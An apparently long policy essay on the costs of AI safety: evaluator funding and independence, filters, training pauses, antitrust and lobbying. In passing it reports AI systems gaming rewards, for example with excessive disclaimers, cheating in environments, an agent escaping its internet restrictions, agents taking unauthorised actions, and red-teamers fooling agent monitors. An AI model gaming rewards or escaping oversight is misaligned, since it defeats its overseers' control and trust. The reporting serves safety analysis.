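A large developer could easily afford a $10 million inquiry. That is 0.06 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about 80 minutes of sales, and 0.3 per cent of OpenAI's average quarterly revenue in 2025. For an evaluator, it is a great deal of money. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each of the organisation's three main lines of work in 2026, and one such inquiry would have used up two-thirds of the $15 million total.

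Some useful outside work costs little. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the researcher, playing a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. In October a METR employee and a Redwood employee did similar work at OpenAI for three weeks and also found new vulnerabilities. At $150 an hour, the labour would cost $18,000 at Anthropic and $36,000 at OpenAI.

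### Staff, security and the developer's time

METR has about 35 employees, as SE Gyges noted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). If each costs $300,000 a year including overheads, which is my guess, METR spends $10.5 million a year on staff. The true figure may be higher, because good evaluators could also work for the companies they evaluate, most of which can offer shares as well as salaries.

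Evaluators also need strong security, because they hold credentials for models that the public can't use. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for publicly available models and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. A researcher had put the key on a personal cloud server, and a flaw in an AI-written app had silently switched off the login check. METR did not notice sooner partly because its own tests use so many tokens, and partly because it wasn't paying for the credits and so received no bill. It also could not set a spending limit on that key.

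In May attackers went after METR's public systems more systematically. They tried stolen passwords, scanned new services and attempted to trick staff into revealing their logins. METR had a tip that the attackers wanted money and might be looking for access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database containing some outputs from sensitive models, but it found no sign that the attackers had read them. It shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated. It has since hired a head of security, bought more help from its security consultant, Calif, and made plans to add a full-time security engineer.

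Two security specialists at $300,000 each would add $600,000 a year, before the consultant's fees. An evaluator has to pay most of this whether it tests one model or ten, so security takes a larger share of a small organisation's budget. Deeper access also makes an evaluator a more attractive target.

The developer also bears costs. Anthropic's biggest cost in hosting six METR employees at its offices is probably its own staff's time. If each evaluator takes up an hour of an Anthropic researcher's time a day, valued at $300 an hour, that comes to about $450,000 a year. Someone senior also has to read every draft and decide what to redact. OpenAI's staff may also have to verify what colleagues tell Apollo.

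### Donors, developers and taxpayers

Donors pay for most of METR's work. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, nearly five times what it had sought for its three main lines of work that year. That would pay for about seven inquiries at $10 million each, though commitments can cover several years and METR must also pay its staff. METR says it has used donations to hire researchers, an experienced chief operating officer and policy staff.

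Developers contribute mainly in kind. METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. The tokens cost developers less than their list price. If a developer's computing costs half of what it charges, tokens worth $400,000 at list price cost it $200,000, plus any sales it loses because the capacity was in use.

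Taxpayers fund the government institutes. The UK AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year in 2025, probably more than METR will spend in a year even after its fundraising. For 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million, roughly the price of one two-month inquiry, for the American institute that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes also do research and advise their governments, so only part of their budgets pays for testing companies' models.

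### What evaluators accept from the companies they test

METR refuses cash from AI companies for its services but accepts free tokens, as SE Gyges noted. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry. Its donors presumably pay the salaries of the six employees at Anthropic. Transluce takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot.

Commercial testers such as Trajectory Labs and Gray Swan work under contract, so the companies that hire them probably pay them. It is unclear whether OpenAI paid SecureBio to test GPT-6.2 Astra. Apollo has publicly complained about its access at OpenAI, which suggests that any payment has not stopped it from criticizing the company.

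Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially. This rule doesn't forbid fees, and its effect depends on the evaluator's size. A $2 million contract would be a large part of a small non-profit's income, but about 0.003 per cent of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. However, Accenture also sells services built on Claude, and those sales could be worth far more to it than any evaluation fee.

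### The case against METR's independence

SE Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. The essay responds to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the government supervisors who work inside banks. It makes four objections:

- Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR itself has disclosed, and METR works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.
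- METR's 35 or so employees, of whom only some evaluate models, are too few to follow what thousands of people at Anthropic are doing.
- METR's money is not fully separate from Anthropic's. Free tokens are worth a lot, and $10 million of METR's recent funding came from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded that programme. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.
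- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

The objection about donors is weaker than it looks. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving and RAND had a tacit understanding that the $10 million would reach METR, but admits that this can't be proved. Even if they had one, a donor who owns shares in Anthropic may want honest evaluations, either from concern about AI or because a disaster would destroy the value of the shares. The connection is still a conflict of interest that METR's readers should know about.

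METR could also do without most of the free tokens, since its $71 million would buy more than 1,000 days of computing at the rate it used in the Hugging Face inquiry. But it can't buy access to an unreleased model on the open market. METR depends on Anthropic mainly for that access, so paying for its own tokens would make it only slightly less dependent.

The best reply to Gyges is that METR has never claimed the role Amodei's comparison gives it. In a note quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that its top priority was the science of evaluation, and that governments, companies or other outsiders could use the methods it developed. It denied having audited GPT-4 or Claude. Cotra also thinks it is too early to talk of auditing. On this view, someone other than METR has to provide the authority to go with its expert evidence.

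METR's record also counts in its favour. It broke monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI and said so publicly, and it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about an early warning threshold. Its founder, Beth Barnes, sold all her shares in OpenAI, where she used to work, to reduce any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. But outsiders see only the criticism that METR chose to publish, and it has admitted avoiding some disputes over redactions.

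A recent exchange with the British Parliament supports Gyges's point about authority. METR's November assessment found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. The House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in the report. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White said Anthropic could not provide the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A bank supervisor can also keep a bank's secrets from the public, but unlike METR, it can order the bank to change its behaviour.

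I think Gyges is right about authority and staffing, but the objections about money matter less. The social ties are harder to judge, because few people understand frontier models well and many of them know one another. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. METR could easily afford this, and it would give readers better evidence than either side's word.

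### The Gujarat pollution experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the client.

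The study covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them into a treatment group and left the others under the old system. The treatment changed several things:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so their pay no longer came from the plant.
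3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks closely.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solids such as soot). The engineers found that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were inventing acceptable numbers.

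In the treatment group, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants' emissions vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reduction. The regulator penalises extreme violations most heavily, so those plants faced the largest penalties if auditors reported honestly.

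Because the plants were randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that the whole package worked. It is much weaker evidence about any single part, because the treatment plants got the main changes together. A government that copied only the central payment might get a much smaller improvement.

### How far the result carries over to AI

The experiment is most relevant to commercial testers that a developer chooses, pays and may hire again. They face the same temptation as Gujarat's auditors, although a contractor known for missing obvious faults might lose other clients. The experiment is less relevant to METR, which already refuses fees. Central payment would not change METR's incentive to stay on good terms with a company that controls its access.

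Random assignment would be difficult with so few evaluators. If a regulator drew lots to match four qualified organisations with five developers, a biology specialist might be assigned a model whose main danger is hacking. Each evaluator would also have to learn a new company's internal systems, which takes time and exposes more secrets. A regulator could reduce these problems by drawing lots among specialists in one field and keeping each pairing for two or three years.

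Back-checks, in which a second team repeats part of the work, transfer better to AI evaluation. Suppose an evaluator reads 1,000 transcripts and reports that a model deceived its users in two of them. A second team reads a random 200 of the same transcripts and finds ten cases. The first evaluator was careless, lenient or using a different definition, and the regulator can read the ten transcripts to find out which. The second team repeats only a fifth of the reading.

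An engineer in Gujarat could measure particulates and compare the result with a legal limit, but no such limit exists for deception by an AI model, and two honest teams may disagree about whether a transcript shows any. If evaluators were paid for agreeing with the people who recheck their work, they might learn to copy those people's opinions. For now, accuracy bonuses would suit narrower questions, such as whether a filter blocks a fixed list of dangerous requests.

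AI developers may not respond as the plants did, either. The plants cut pollution because a truthful report could lead the regulator to penalize them. Under the White House Accord, a developer faces no penalty for poor evaluation results, so more truthful reports could influence it only through publicity, customers or its own board.

### Levies, government payment and direct fees

The main payment schemes differ in who chooses the evaluator and who can cut off the money.

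| Scheme | Who chooses the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fee | The developer | The evaluator may soften its findings to be hired again |
| Donations | The evaluator and its donors, with the developer's consent | Donors may have their own interests, and access remains voluntary |
| Pooled levy | The body that runs the pool | Large contributors may gain influence over that body |
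| Government payment | A public agency | Budgets and priorities change with politics |

Direct fees are the easiest to arrange, and they let testing grow with the industry. A contract can reduce the conflict of interest if it runs for several years and sets a fee in advance that is owed whatever the findings. The developer can still choose another evaluator when the contract ends.

A pooled levy would take that choice away, because every developer above some size would pay in and an independent body would hire the evaluators. A levy of 0.1 per cent on Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would raise about $68 million a year, almost as much as METR raised from donors in six months. A levy on revenue would collect little from a new company with a dangerous model and few customers, so legislators might base part of it on training compute.

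Industry levies already fund some regulators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, gets nearly all its money from charges on those banks. The industry therefore pays for its own examiners, as it would with paid AI evaluators, but the Office has legal powers and an individual bank can't refuse to pay. New York's RAISE Act also divides its new office's costs among large developers, although it doesn't require the office to hire evaluators.

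Government funding suits work that involves state secrets, such as testing whether a model can help someone develop nuclear weapons. It also gives the agency a reason to build its own expertise. But a government that wants its national AI companies to succeed has a conflict of interest too, and a small budget limits what an institute can examine. The American institute's $10 million appropriation for 2024 would not have paid for many detailed investigations.

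Public money doesn't guarantee access, since the British and American institutes have relied largely on voluntary agreements with developers. In the EU, by contrast, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and require the provider to give them access. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

These schemes can be combined. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress let American companies keep paying their own financial auditors, but it set up a separate board to inspect the auditors' work and funded it mainly through a levy on listed companies. A similar arrangement for AI would let developers keep hiring specialists directly, while a levy paid for a board to repeat some of the specialists' work. If developers spent $100 million a year on outside evaluation and the board repeated a tenth of the work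 at the same price, the levy would need to raise about $10 million a year, plus the board's running costs.

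## The cost of safeguards, delays and restricted releases

Testing a model can cost much less than acting on the results. A developer may have to screen every request, remove one of the model's abilities, or withhold a release from some or all customers. Companies don't report these costs as safety spending. The best evidence comes from engineers' measurements of filters and from companies' own accounts of what they paused.

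### What filters cost to run

A filter, or classifier, reads users' requests and the main model's answers and cuts off exchanges that look dangerous. It has to check harmless exchanges too, so the developer pays for extra computation on all the traffic the filter screens. The filter also annoys customers when it blocks a harmless request.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how filters against jailbreaks affected computation and refusals at Anthropic. They listed permitted and forbidden topics, had models generate examples of each, and trained one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers. In automated tests, the filtered model refused more than 95 per cent of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 14 per cent without the filters. The filters added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. Refusals on real traffic rose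 by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic said was not statistically significant in its sample of 5,000 conversations.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that needs much less computation. Its first stage is a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces as it writes, so checking every exchange adds almost no work. The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a small language model for a second look. A false alarm from the probe only triggers that second look, so the probe can be oversensitive without bothering many users. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1 per cent. Protection did not suffer, and red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in roughly 1,700 hours of attacks.

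The new system refused 0.05 per cent of requests in a month-long trial on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that a filter of the older type refused 0.073 per cent on production traffic, so the like-for-like fall is about a third. The earlier figure of 0.38 per cent is not comparable, because it is a rise in refusals estimated from a small sample, while the 0.05 per cent is the share of requests that the filter flagged, some of which were presumably dangerous. A version without the probe refused fewer requests, 0.036 per cent, but cost about eight times as much to run.

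Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing to answer customers' requests, and screens every request. The 2025 filters would add $2.37 billion a year, and the 2026 filters about $100 million. If customers sent a billion requests a day, the 2026 filters would block 500,000 of them.

These measurements cover only filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few customers ask about. Filters against hacking probably block more legitimate work, because defenders and attackers study the same flaws.

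Monitoring AI agents inside the company costs more, judging by OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Simple detectors check every token the agents produce and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored.

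If the developer in the example also spent $2 billion a year on training and test runs that needed such monitoring, the monitoring would cost $400 million, four times as much as its customer filters. That cost may fall, because OpenAI made its estimate when its system was only weeks old, and Anthropic's engineers cut the cost of their filters by about 96 per cent in a year.

### Abilities removed or withheld

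Filters can't protect a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can run it without them. The Chinese company Moonshot therefore removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Moonshot acted amid growing fears that autonomous AI could greatly increase hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

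A security firm that attacks its clients' systems to find weaknesses still got a much better tool than the previous Kimi model, which had scored only 33 per cent on the test. But the firm also suffered a real loss, because the released model's failure rate was 19 per cent, double the 9.5 per cent of the model Moonshot could have released.

Most customers don't buy a model to write attacks. Maier noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that most of Moonshot's announcement was a list of benchmark gains. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reported that by 3 December the model led open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It could still be slightly worse at ordinary programming than a version with the attack skills, because knowing how attacks work helps a programmer spot flaws. Measuring the difference would require running both versions on the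 same programming tasks, and presumably only Moonshot has both. Customers and criminals who badly want the missing skill can also train the downloaded model further.

Anthropic instead keeps the ability but reserves it for selected partners with Mythos access. The filters on the public Fable 5 block malware development and the writing of offensive exploits, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic kept this division for version 5.1 in September, so it is a lasting policy and not a short delay. It mainly affects customers who do legitimate security or biology work but lack Mythos access.

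Restricting access to Mythos costs Anthropic the revenue from work that Fable blocks and Mythos would have done, minus whatever those customers spend on Fable anyway. If unrestricted access would have raised third-quarter revenue by 1 per cent, which is a guess, the restriction cost about $170 million in that quarter. Mythos partners may face costs too. After the summer's break-ins, Anthropic asked outside organisations that test its models with reduced cyber safeguards to seal their test environments, check them before each evaluation and monitor runs live. It is preparing similar practices for the partners.

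### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

Both companies interrupted reinforcement learning, and Anthropic also delayed product work. In the table, "environments" are the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning and the software they run in.

| Start | Company | What it stopped or undid | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Part of the training of Mythos Preview | Three days' training discarded |
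| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | About a month |
| Spring | Anthropic | Most new product features | Until early summer for most teams |
| Late July | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Summer, after the break-ins | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August |
| August | OpenAI | Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Varied by task |
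| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | No more than 11 days |

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. The company immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the affected work case by case. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads still had to be moved to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

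OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra for a separate reason. On 7 August it determined that the model might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI began rolling out the model in early September, about four weeks after the announcement. The true delay could be shorter or longer, because the planned release date was unclear.

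OpenAI paused training a second time after an agent with no permission to use the internet found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through a service that looks up website addresses (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). That happened on 20 September, and training resumed on 1 October (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). In between, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their own restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so other companies also benefited from the work. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

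Anthropic's interruptions began before any of the summer's incidents became public. In February its staff noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards, for instance by adding excessive disclaimers to look honest, and went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier. In April the company froze changes to its training environments because staff were building new ones faster than they could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

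Some of that month's cost is hard to call a safety cost. A model that learns to cheat on programming tasks is dangerous, but it is also a worse programmer, so Anthropic would have wanted to fix many of the environments for that reason alone.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the move alongside the summer's pauses, but Anthropic says it was part of a security drive that began in early April. If each engineer costs $500,000 a year and the transfer lasted three months, their pay came to about $19 million. Anthropic would have paid them anyway, so the cost of the move is the value of the features they would otherwise have built.

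### What a month's delay costs

A pause in training doesn't always delay a product. If one model is waiting for its final safety tests, pausing another model's training for two weeks may not change the first model's release date. When a release is delayed, the cost depends mostly on what happens afterwards.

Take a developer whose new model will bring in $400 million a month more than its old one. The sum is invented, but it is modest beside Anthropic's growth: the company's average monthly revenue rose by about $1.8 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. Assume also that:

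- the new model will sell for six months before a successor replaces it;
- half of the extra revenue pays for the computing that serves customers, which leaves half as margin;
- money received a year later is worth 10 per cent less to the company.

The developer then delays the release by a month.

| What happens next | Revenue lost | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| The successor also slips by a month | None | $10 million |
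| The successor arrives on its original date | $400 million | $200 million |
| The successor arrives on time, and some customers leave for a rival | $880 million | $440 million |

If the successor is delayed too, the model still sells for six months and brings in the full $2.4 billion, but a month later. The company waits an extra month for $1.2 billion of margin, which costs it about $10 million. Each later model that is delayed will cost it a similar amount, until it gets back on schedule.

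If the successor arrives on time, the delayed model is on sale for only five months, and the company permanently loses one month's revenue. The last row also includes the loss of customers worth $40 million a month who switch to a rival during the delay and stay away for a year.

A headline figure of $400 million for the cost of this developer's safety delay would therefore be 40 times the actual cost to the company if the successor is also delayed. If the successor arrives on time and no customers leave, it would still be double the actual cost, because it doesn't subtract what the company saved by providing less computing.

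A delay can also save money. Reuters reported that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Each incident takes staff time to investigate and could lead to a legal claim. If a month's delay prevented one serious break-in, it might save as much as it cost.

### When rivals don't wait

In the worst case above, $240 million of the $440 million comes from customers leaving for a rival. They leave because the rival has a better product, so most of that loss would disappear if every developer waited for the same month. Waiting would therefore cost each company less if the others waited too, but a company could gain the most by carrying on while the others waited, a situation economists model as a race.

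AI companies are under strong pressure not to slow down. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, which they would have to justify with steadily better models. Their customers can also switch to open-weight models, which may be cheaper to run.

A pause by one company does not necessarily make the world safer. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by a single developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. If the least cautious developers caught up, everyone might be less safe. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all developers to pause for six months, but no developer paused.

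Events in 2026 show that companies will voluntarily pause for a few weeks after something has gone badly wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic also had training paused at around the same time that summer, so each probably lost less ground to the other than if it had paused alone. Cotra thinks companies could slow down further without waiting for anyone, but she expects that reducing the risk of permanently losing control of AI will take shared standards across the whole industry, including in other countries.

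### The legal risk of waiting together

Developers that agreed to pause together could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law that prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds "per se", without hearing a justification. An agreement to limit output is a classic example, and a joint pause is, on its face, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

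Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not accept safety as a defence. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, calling it an attack on the basic policy of the Act. Felstead acknowledges that courts might be more lenient about AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation, including suits by state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy.

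The antitrust risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement to challenge. A signed commitment to stop carries the most risk. An arrangement in which each developer separately hires the same auditor to test its models and trigger pauses is easier to defend than a signed commitment, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. Rules for notice, verification and penalties make a pause credible to competitors, but they are also evidence of an agreement.

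The first test of these arguments came on 18 September 2026, when four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. Their central claim is that the companies agreed to slow down, which makes a paid subscription worth less than it would have been under competition (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on pacing and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly responded favourably. They don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

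The plaintiffs will probably find it hardest to prove that there was an agreement. Competitors may lawfully reach the same decision separately, even when each knows what the others are doing. The summer's pauses came before 12 September, so they can't have resulted from a deal made that day. OpenAI's later pause had its own cause, the escape on 20 September. But three rivals publicly supported a public proposal within hours, which is better evidence of coordination than silence would be, and a court may want to know what the companies said to one another in private.

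Damages could be large, because successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their loss. If a court found that 10 million subscribers had paid $20 a month for six months for a product worth 5 per cent less than it should have been, their loss would be $60 million and the companies would owe $180 million.

Amodei had anticipated the problem in the essay, where he asked the American government to mediate safety talks between the companies, or at least enable them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements, but replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin. The two positions are compatible, since a company can improve its own safeguards without talking to competitors. The waiver would matter later, when companies discuss who stops, when and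 for how long.

Outside the companies, there is more support for guidance than for an exemption. The US Chamber of Commerce reported in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents have asked them to protect safety work. Felstead wants any new guidance to state when courts should weigh a pause's benefits instead of condemning it outright. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies, which could serve as cover for ordinary collusion.

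Congress could largely remove the problem by requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a defined threshold, because companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. President Trump told reporters in September, when asked about AI, that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

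## Policy teams, lobbying and political spending

At least 99 bills in the current Congress relate to AI, and about half of them aim to reduce its harms, according to a count cited in the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). AI companies employ policy teams to follow such bills and try to change them. Federal law requires companies to disclose some of this work, so the public figures for it are better than those for testing or safeguards.

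### What policy teams do and what they must disclose

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that lobby the federal government to report their spending every quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000. The Act defines lobbying as contacts with members of Congress, their staff and senior executive-branch officials about law or policy, and preparation for those contacts. Much of a policy team's work falls outside that definition.

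| Task | Example | In the federal report? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking laws | Working out which AI bills would affect the company | Only as preparation for contacting officials |
| Answering consultations | Commenting on a proposed export rule | No, if the agency publicly asked for comments |
| Briefing officials | Showing Senate staff what a new model can do | Usually, if the talk turns to law or policy |
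| Preparing filings | Listing the company's owners for New York | No |
| Lobbying | Asking a senator to change a clause | Yes |

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter names seven employees as lobbyists. They contacted both houses of Congress, the White House and the Commerce and Treasury departments about more than a dozen bills, on subjects including export controls, military procurement, energy, children's online safety and jobs. The form has no space for a company's position on a bill or the amount it spent on each one, so an outsider can't tell which side Anthropic took or how much of the total it spent lobbying on safety rules.

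The disclosure records also list lobbyists' earlier government jobs. According to LegiList, a website that compiles these records, one of Anthropic's seven lobbyists was a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another had been chief of staff to a Republican House member.

Companies can choose between accounting methods, which makes their totals harder to compare. Method A uses the Act's definition and covers only federal lobbying. Method C uses a tax-law definition that also covers state lobbying and appeals to the public. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic used Method A and the chip maker Nvidia used Method C.

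### Lobbying totals

The table gives federal lobbying in millions of dollars, as far as possible from the companies' own reports.

| Company | 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 |
| Google | 13.10 | 2.9 | 3.57 |
| Microsoft | 9.36 | about 2.3 | 2.69 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | 1.29 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 3.13 | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | about 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

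The 2025 totals for the four largest spenders come from Bloomberg, as quoted in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Most of the 2026 figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

Together the six companies spent about $60 million on federal lobbying in 2025. That is 1.1 per cent of the $5.33 billion that all organisations spent, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*. Meta's total is a poor guide to what it spends on AI policy, because its lobbyists also work on child safety, privacy and other issues arising from its social networks.

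Anthropic and OpenAI, the two specialist AI developers, initially spent very little on lobbying. Anthropic reported $720,000 for 2024 and $3.53 million for the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a summary of a *Financial Times* story, reports that OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years. Anthropic's record lobbying spending in the second quarter was still less than 0.02 per cent of its revenue for those three months.

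Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). A year earlier, Meta spent $5.8 million, Google $3.6 million and Microsoft $2 million (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025). POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the same quarter of 2026, up 23 per cent on the second quarter and 61 per cent on a year earlier.

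### Why the totals disagree

POGO's percentages imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent $6.1 million in the second quarter, but their own reports add up to only $4.42 million. POGO probably also counted the reports that outside lobbying firms file about the same clients. A company is supposed to include its payments to those firms in its own figure, as LegiList explains, so adding both counts the fees twice.

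Ithildin, a website with no named author, makes the same calculation for OpenAI. It adds the roughly $5 million that OpenAI reported for 2023 to 2025 to the amounts that three outside firms reported, and gets $6.95 million. If OpenAI followed the reporting rules, the correct total is roughly $5 million.

POGO's growth rates are still informative if it counted every quarter in the same way. Its dollar total is probably too high, because its figures exceeded the companies' own reports by about 38 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and about 22 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. If the $7.5 million exceeds their reports by a similar proportion, the three companies would have reported between $5.4 million and $6.2 million for the third quarter.

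Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), an analysis by a group that campaigns against money in politics, also differs from Axios on Google's spending. It reports $5.3 million for Alphabet, Google's parent, in the second quarter, while Axios reports $3.57 million for Google. Outside firms' fees probably don't explain the gap, because the two agree on Meta's spending. Issue One may have included other Alphabet companies that file their own reports.

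Estimates of all AI lobbying are even less precise. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. A later analysis by the same outlet put the first quarter of 2026 above $53 million, up 36 per cent on a year earlier (Oprysko, 2026, *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*). That would make the first quarter of 2025 about $39 million, more than the reported fourth-quarter record, so the two analyses must have counted different things.

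Both totals also include many organisations that don't build AI models. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on AI at least once in 2025. Their clients included hospitals, banks, manufacturers and media companies.

### Europe and the states

In the EU's Transparency Register, companies declare roughly what they spend each year on lobbying EU institutions. In October 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, added up the entries for the digital industry and got about €151 million a year. Meta declared about €10 million, Microsoft €7 million and Google €4.5 million. These figures cover lobbying on all subjects, including advertising rules and competition law, so the share spent on the AI Act is unknown.

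American states keep their own lobbying registers, with different definitions and deadlines, and nobody publishes a total comparable to the federal one. If a company using Method A spent millions lobbying on SB 53 or the RAISE Act, none of that spending would appear in its federal reports.

### Election money

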